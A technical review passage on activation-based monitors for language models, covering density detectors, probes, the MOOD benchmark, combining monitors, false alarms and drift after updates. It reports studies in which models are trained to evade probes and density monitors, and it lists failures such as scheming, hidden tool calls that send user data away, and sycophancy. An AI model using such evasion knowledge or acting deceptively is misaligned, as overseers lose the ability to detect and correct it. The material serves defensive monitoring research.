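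In all three tests described above, the people who proposed the monitor also designed the attacks on it. They know its weaknesses better than anyone, but they have less reason to keep looking once an attack has failed. Attacks by a separate team that wants to break the monitor would be stronger evidence. When JBShield's designers ran their own informed attacks on it, the success rate was 0%, but another team's attack reached 53%.

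Even a low success rate can be too high if attackers have many chances. If each request had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten different requests would get at least one harmful answer about 52% of the time. The researchers think success depends mainly on the request. If so, repeating the same request would help little, but the attacker could still try others.

A mathematical guarantee would not depend on particular attacks, because it would cover every attack within stated limits, such as a maximum change to an image. For image classifiers, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes a detector of unfamiliar images with such guarantees. None of the three monitors above has one, and limits would be hard to choose for text because an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt.

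### Models that were never trained against the monitor

An outside attacker can revise a prompt or a model thousands of times, using the monitor's score as a guide. A model that becomes deceptive during ordinary training has not been optimized against that score if the developer kept the monitor out of training, so a monitor that fails against the outside attacker could still catch the deceptive model.

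Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, provide some evidence for this distinction. They showed models 32 earlier responses with a monitor's verdict on each, half of them flagged. To test evasion, they told the models to produce another response like the unflagged ones. They fixed the words of that response, so a model could succeed only by changing its activations. Without special training, Llama-3.1-8B did not evade the probes, although its activations moved slightly in the direction that would lower the score.

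The researchers then trained a version of the model to evade probes. On ten concepts held out of this training, including deception and sycophancy, the probes' average recall fell to 4% at a 1% false positive rate. But a Mahalanobis detector not used in the training flagged 99.3% of the evasive responses at the same false positive rate. This matches the earlier finding that getting past probes doesn't usually mean getting past a density monitor. When the researchers also trained a model against the Mahalanobis detector, it evaded both the detector and the probes.

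The density monitor's success thus depended on the model never having been trained against it. Developers can try to keep the monitor's scores out of training, but indirect pressure is harder to avoid. If they repeatedly retrain or discard models that the monitor flags, they may select models that pass it while still being deceptive. Training against a monitor doesn't always ruin it, however. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking, a monitor kept working even when its score served as a penalty during training.

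The experiment may make evasion look easier than it is, because the researchers supplied the words and the model never had to plan and carry out a deception while controlling its activations. A model that had to do both might do neither well. But a deceptive model might not need to control its activations at all, since they could fall within the range the monitor treats as normal without any training against the monitor.

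## Combining density scores with trained classifiers

A developer can use a trained classifier and a density monitor together. If the two miss different cases, the combination should catch more than either does alone. The broadest test of this idea is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues released in May 2026.

### The MOOD benchmark

Existing guard models have already seen most known kinds of failure in training, so it is hard to find one that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure and used them as test sets:

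- jailbreaks, such as harmful requests written in a cipher
- missing tools, where the assistant claims that a failed function call succeeded, or calls a function that doesn't exist
- hidden tool calls, where it does something nobody asked for, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger, and doesn't mention it
- insecure code
- scheming, where its written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection
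- extreme sycophancy
- controlling advice, which subtly steers users into harming themselves

They tested four detectors of unfamiliar data. The first takes the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models. The second measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations predicts a new conversation. The third is a Mahalanobis detector fitted to activations from the safe conversations. The fourth asks an instruction-tuned model how certain it is that the conversation is acceptable.

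The ensemble replaces the single guard model, while the other scores are added to the guard's:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_unfamiliar(x)

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they needed no examples of the held-out failures to set it. They set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22, so the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%.

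### Results by failure and model size

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, adding the Mahalanobis and perplexity scores raised average recall from 39% to 45% (46% in another of the paper's tables). This average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, 91% of which the guard caught by itself. On the seven held-out failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%.

| Held-out failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
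|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

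Jailbreaks account for over 40% of the total improvement. The two kinds of deception about function calls are the closest to ordinary lying, and every version of the monitor missed nearly all of them. The guard with the Mahalanobis score caught only 2.7% of the missing-tool cases, the kind that Feng and colleagues use as their main example. Perplexity did even worse, probably because it averages over the whole conversation and only a few tokens of such a lie are unusual.

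The other two detectors helped less. The ensemble averaged 29.5% over the seven failures, slightly worse than a single guard. Adding the model's stated uncertainty to the guard's score gave 34.0%.

The gain also depends on how many false alarms a service can accept. In the paper, adding the Mahalanobis score raised recall by an average of 12 percentage points at a 2% false positive rate, but by only about 1 point at 0.5%. Density scores may therefore help least where bad cases are rare and the threshold must be strict.

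The next table gives the average over the seven held-out failures for each base model.

| Base model | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 35.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 26.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.1% | 37.0% |

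The smallest Qwen guard with both scores matches a guard 20 times its size without them, a result the paper emphasises. But the smallest Gemma guard with both scores is still worse than the 9B and 27B guards alone. The largest Gemma model gained almost nothing from the two scores together. The researchers suspect that they trained it with unsuitable settings. The rule for choosing λ may also have contributed, since losing a single familiar case out of 784 rules out a larger value.

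### A guard model is not a linear probe

The benchmark from Feng and colleagues consists of finished conversations, which the guard, a separate model, processes as text while the Mahalanobis detector uses the guard's activations. Feng and colleagues did not test a linear probe on a monitored model's activations. Their results therefore show whether a conversation is unfamiliar to the guard, but provide no evidence about the internal state of the model that wrote it.

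The guard still resembles a probe, because its verdict comes from a classification head, usually linear, on its last-token activation. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the same activation is from normal in every direction. In the activations of the largest Qwen guard, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe, while deception about function calls and insecure code lay far from that line. This resembles the earlier two-dimensional picture, in which a density monitor catches shifts at right angles to the probe's direction. But the distance was rarely large enough to trigger an alarm, so recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2% on that model.

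The result also depends heavily on which activations the detector reads. The researchers tried activations from the original Gemma model and from the guard, each with three pooling rules. Using the guard's last-token activations raised the paper's average by 6 points, while the other five combinations raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. They made this comparison on the held-out failures, so a developer who has no such examples may gain less than 6 points. All three combinations that used the original model's activations were among the weaker five, which is discouraging for density monitors that read a model that hasn't been trained to recognise harm.

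More varied labelled data may help more than a density score. When the researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on six of the held-out failures and tested it on the seventh, average recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the narrow guard with both scores. Recall on scheming reached 81.6%. Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, since training on one kind of function-call deception helps with the other. But a real developer's known failures would also overlap with new ones, so this is a reasonable baseline.

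### Ways to combine two monitors

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if either monitor fires. The combined false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two separate rates, so each monitor needs a stricter threshold than it would use alone. Suppose a probe alone catches 60 of 100 bad cases at a 1% false positive rate. If the developer splits that 1% evenly between the probe and a density monitor, the probe now catches 55 cases and the density monitor catches 15. If those 15 are all among the 55, the total falls from 60 to 55. If the two monitors miss cases independently, the total is about 62, and if they catch entirely different cases, it is 70.

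A weighted sum can also catch cases that both monitors find slightly suspicious. Suppose each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal traffic, the two have a correlation of ρ, and bad cases raise them by a and b. For Gaussian scores, the best weighted sum separates bad cases from normal ones by

√((a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²))

standard deviations. With a = 2 and b = 1, the stronger monitor catches 37% of bad cases at a 1% false positive rate. Adding an uncorrelated second monitor raises this to 46%. But if the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives 2, which is what the stronger monitor achieves alone, so the second one is useless.

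On Gaussian activations, a linear probe's score and a Mahalanobis score are uncorrelated, but combining them helps only if the Mahalanobis score responds to the bad cases. In 4,096 dimensions, with a shift of five standard deviations and a probe 60 degrees off the shift's direction, adding the Mahalanobis score raises recall from 57% by less than one point. With a shift of 16 standard deviations and a probe 86 degrees off, the probe alone catches 11%, the Mahalanobis detector 67%, and the best weighted sum about 75%. The combination is thus most useful for large shifts that the probe mostly misses. Finding the best weights requires examples of such shifts, so a rule like the one in MOOD is needed for unknown failures.

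The third arrangement is a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens every case and passes suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. A cascade saves compute, but bad cases that the first stage misses never reach the second. If the first stage catches 90% of bad cases and the second catches 80% of those, the cascade catches 72% overall.

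McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade from a linear probe and a language-model monitor. They ran the language model only on the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the two monitors' scores for those cases. The cascade beat either monitor alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. However, half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between the two classes. In a service where one conversation in 10,000 is bad, the median conversation is harmless, so a cascade should send the highest-scoring conversations to the second monitor instead.

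### Evidence that different errors matter

The strongest practical evidence concerns a probe and a text classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of the Claude model that is answering. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, combining this probe with a small external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, but this probably made little difference, because equal weights were nearly as good.

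In the production version, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores. Over a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, and it needed about 40 times less computing than running a larger classifier on everything. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the earlier cascade without a probe, which is equivalent to 1.7 in 198,000. This is weak evidence that the probe made the system safer, while the evidence that it reduced computing is much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a text classifier, and Feng and colleagues combined a density score with a text classifier, but neither team tested a density monitor together with a linear probe on the same model's activations.

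Two monitors can also miss the same cases even if they were trained on different data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 ways of reading harm from activations with each model's own refusals, across 15 models. At the same false alarm rate, monitors reading activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. But these monitors' scores largely followed the model's decision to refuse, so a prompt that persuades the model to comply is likely to lower the score too. Monitors reading activations at the end of the user's request were more independent of that decision but caught fewer harmful prompts than refusals did. Developers choosing a second monitor should therefore measure how many of the first monitor's misses it catches, as well as its own accuracy.

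### False alarms when bad cases are rare

In the earlier example of a service where 100 conversations in a million are bad, a monitor with 99% recall and a 15% false positive rate, similar to the layerwise backdoor monitor's, would catch about 99 of the bad conversations but also flag about 150,000 harmless ones.

| Monitor | Bad cases caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
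| 99% recall, 15% false positives | 99 | about 150,000 | about 1,500 |
| 60% recall, 1% false positives | 60 | about 10,000 | about 170 |
| The first monitor, then a check with 90% recall and 1% false positives | 89 | about 1,500 | about 17 |

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the first monitor creates 12,500 hours of work and the second about 830. The cascade in the last row is far better, but only if the check clears 99% of the harmless conversations it receives. The first monitor has selected the strangest harmless conversations, which the check may also misclassify. If the check flags 10% of them, there are 15,000 false alarms, or about 170 per catch again.

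The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of bad conversations, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. For half of the alarms to be real at 60% recall, F would have to be about 0.006%, or 60 false alarms in a million conversations. Checking that a monitor meets such a target requires hundreds of thousands of harmless examples. MOOD has 2,160.

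*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured the same effect on detectors that read an AI agent's record of actions. In 11 earlier evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks were 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the proportion of harmless cases that looked suspicious was changed.

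### Drift and model updates

A density monitor is especially sensitive to changes in normal use. The guard with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations, while the guard alone flagged none. If such conversations made up 1% of a service's traffic, they would nearly double its false alarms. Adding only 20 Swahili examples to the detector's trusted data cut the rate to 7.6% without reducing recall on the seven failures, but someone has to notice the problem before making this repair.

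Changing the model can cause the same problem even if the traffic doesn't change. Suppose an update moves each of 4,096 whitened coordinates by a quarter of a standard deviation. By the earlier calculation, a Mahalanobis detector with its old threshold would flag about 67% of normal activations. The scores of a linear probe in a typical direction would shift by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would change a 1% false positive rate to about 2% or 0.5%, depending on the sign of the shift.

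Probes still need checking after a model update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models and reused them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced the AUROC by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. A small drop in AUROC could come with a larger practical loss. For probes that detect high-stakes conversations, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

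The information was usually still there, since retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The experiments did not include density monitors, but the same map should work for them at least in part. The alternative is to refit the density on the updated model, which also needs no labels. Refitting assumes that the update has not worsened the model's behaviour on the trusted set. If fine-tuning has made the model more sycophantic, the refitted density will count its sycophantic answers as normal.

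A monitor can stay confident after a model update has made it inaccurate, so its confidence is not a reliable warning. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added noise to a toxicity classifier's input vectors until it did no better than chance, and it still made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence. They equate the noise with a rotation of about one degree, but by their formula the Gaussian version rotates a vector of 896 numbers by about 30 degrees, so real updates may well change the vectors less. A developer can only find out whether a monitor still works by testing it on a labelled set after every update.

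### Bad examples in the trusted set

If 20 harmless Swahili examples can make the detector accept the language, a few undetected bad examples might make it accept a new kind of failure. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that a completely clean dataset is rare in practice, because nobody knows the anomalies beforehand.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on sensor data from a water treatment plant. They mixed recorded attacks into the normal training data at rates of 1% to 10%. Performance fell most for detectors based on distances and local density, while one based on principal components stayed fairly stable. A detector's accuracy with clean data did not predict how robust it would be to this contamination. Activations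 have far more dimensions than these 44 sensor readings, so the ranking may not apply to them.

The classical way to protect a Mahalanobis detector from bad examples in its trusted data is the minimum covariance determinant. This method looks for the most compact subset of a chosen size and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone, so a few distant bad examples have no influence. Choosing the size requires knowing roughly how many bad examples there are, and *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that most robust methods need this figure in advance. The method can also discard rare but legitimate uses, such as fiction or an uncommon language, which the monitor will then flag. It does not protect against bad behaviour that is common in the trusted set or looks ordinary.

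### Running costs

A density score takes little compute. At 4,096 dimensions, a full Mahalanobis distance takes about 34 million operations, compared with about 8,000 for a linear probe. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 16 billion operations to process one token, so the compute added by one distance per response is negligible. Scoring every token at all 32 layers would add about 7% to the model's compute.

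MOOD's detectors need more compute because they don't reuse the monitored model's activations. The guard is a separate model, and perplexity requires another. Once the guard is running, the Mahalanobis score adds almost no compute, and on Gemma 2 9B it provided most of the gain. Running a second 9-billion-parameter model for the last percentage point of recall is harder to justify.

A service with spare computing power could instead ask a language model whether a response is a problem. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found this a reasonable baseline, though probes did substantially better with enough training data. For most services, human review will probably cost more than any of these calculations.

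### Reviewing an alarm that names no fault

A reviewer at least knows what to look for when a probe raises an alarm, but not when a density monitor does. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that many false alarms erode trust and can lead people to ignore real ones.

The layers where an anomaly appears can hint at its cause. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* splits the anomaly score by layer and reports that jailbreaks stand out most in early layers, openly harmful requests in middle layers and backdoors in late ones. But half of the backdoors tested on Llama-3-8B were clearest in the middle third, so the layer is only a hint. A weighted sum loses this information, so the system should store each monitor's score separately. A high density score with a low probe score suggests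 a different problem than a low density score with a high probe score.

The reviewer can then look at the nearest trusted examples and change one thing at a time in the flagged conversation. If translating it into English removes the alarm, the language was probably the cause. If deleting a single odd phrase removes both the alarm and a strange answer, the phrase may be a trigger. For the few cases that remain, the reviewer can compare losses under small weight changes, which is slow but gives a different kind of evidence.

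Grouping similar alarms saves the most work. If a thousand flagged conversations are in Swahili, reviewers can check a small sample and make one decision for the whole group. They have to check the sample for bad behaviour as well as language, because whatever goes into the trusted set becomes harder to detect.

An unexplained alarm is rarely enough reason to block a user, but it can justify a second check or a delay before an agent does something irreversible, such as sending money or deleting files.
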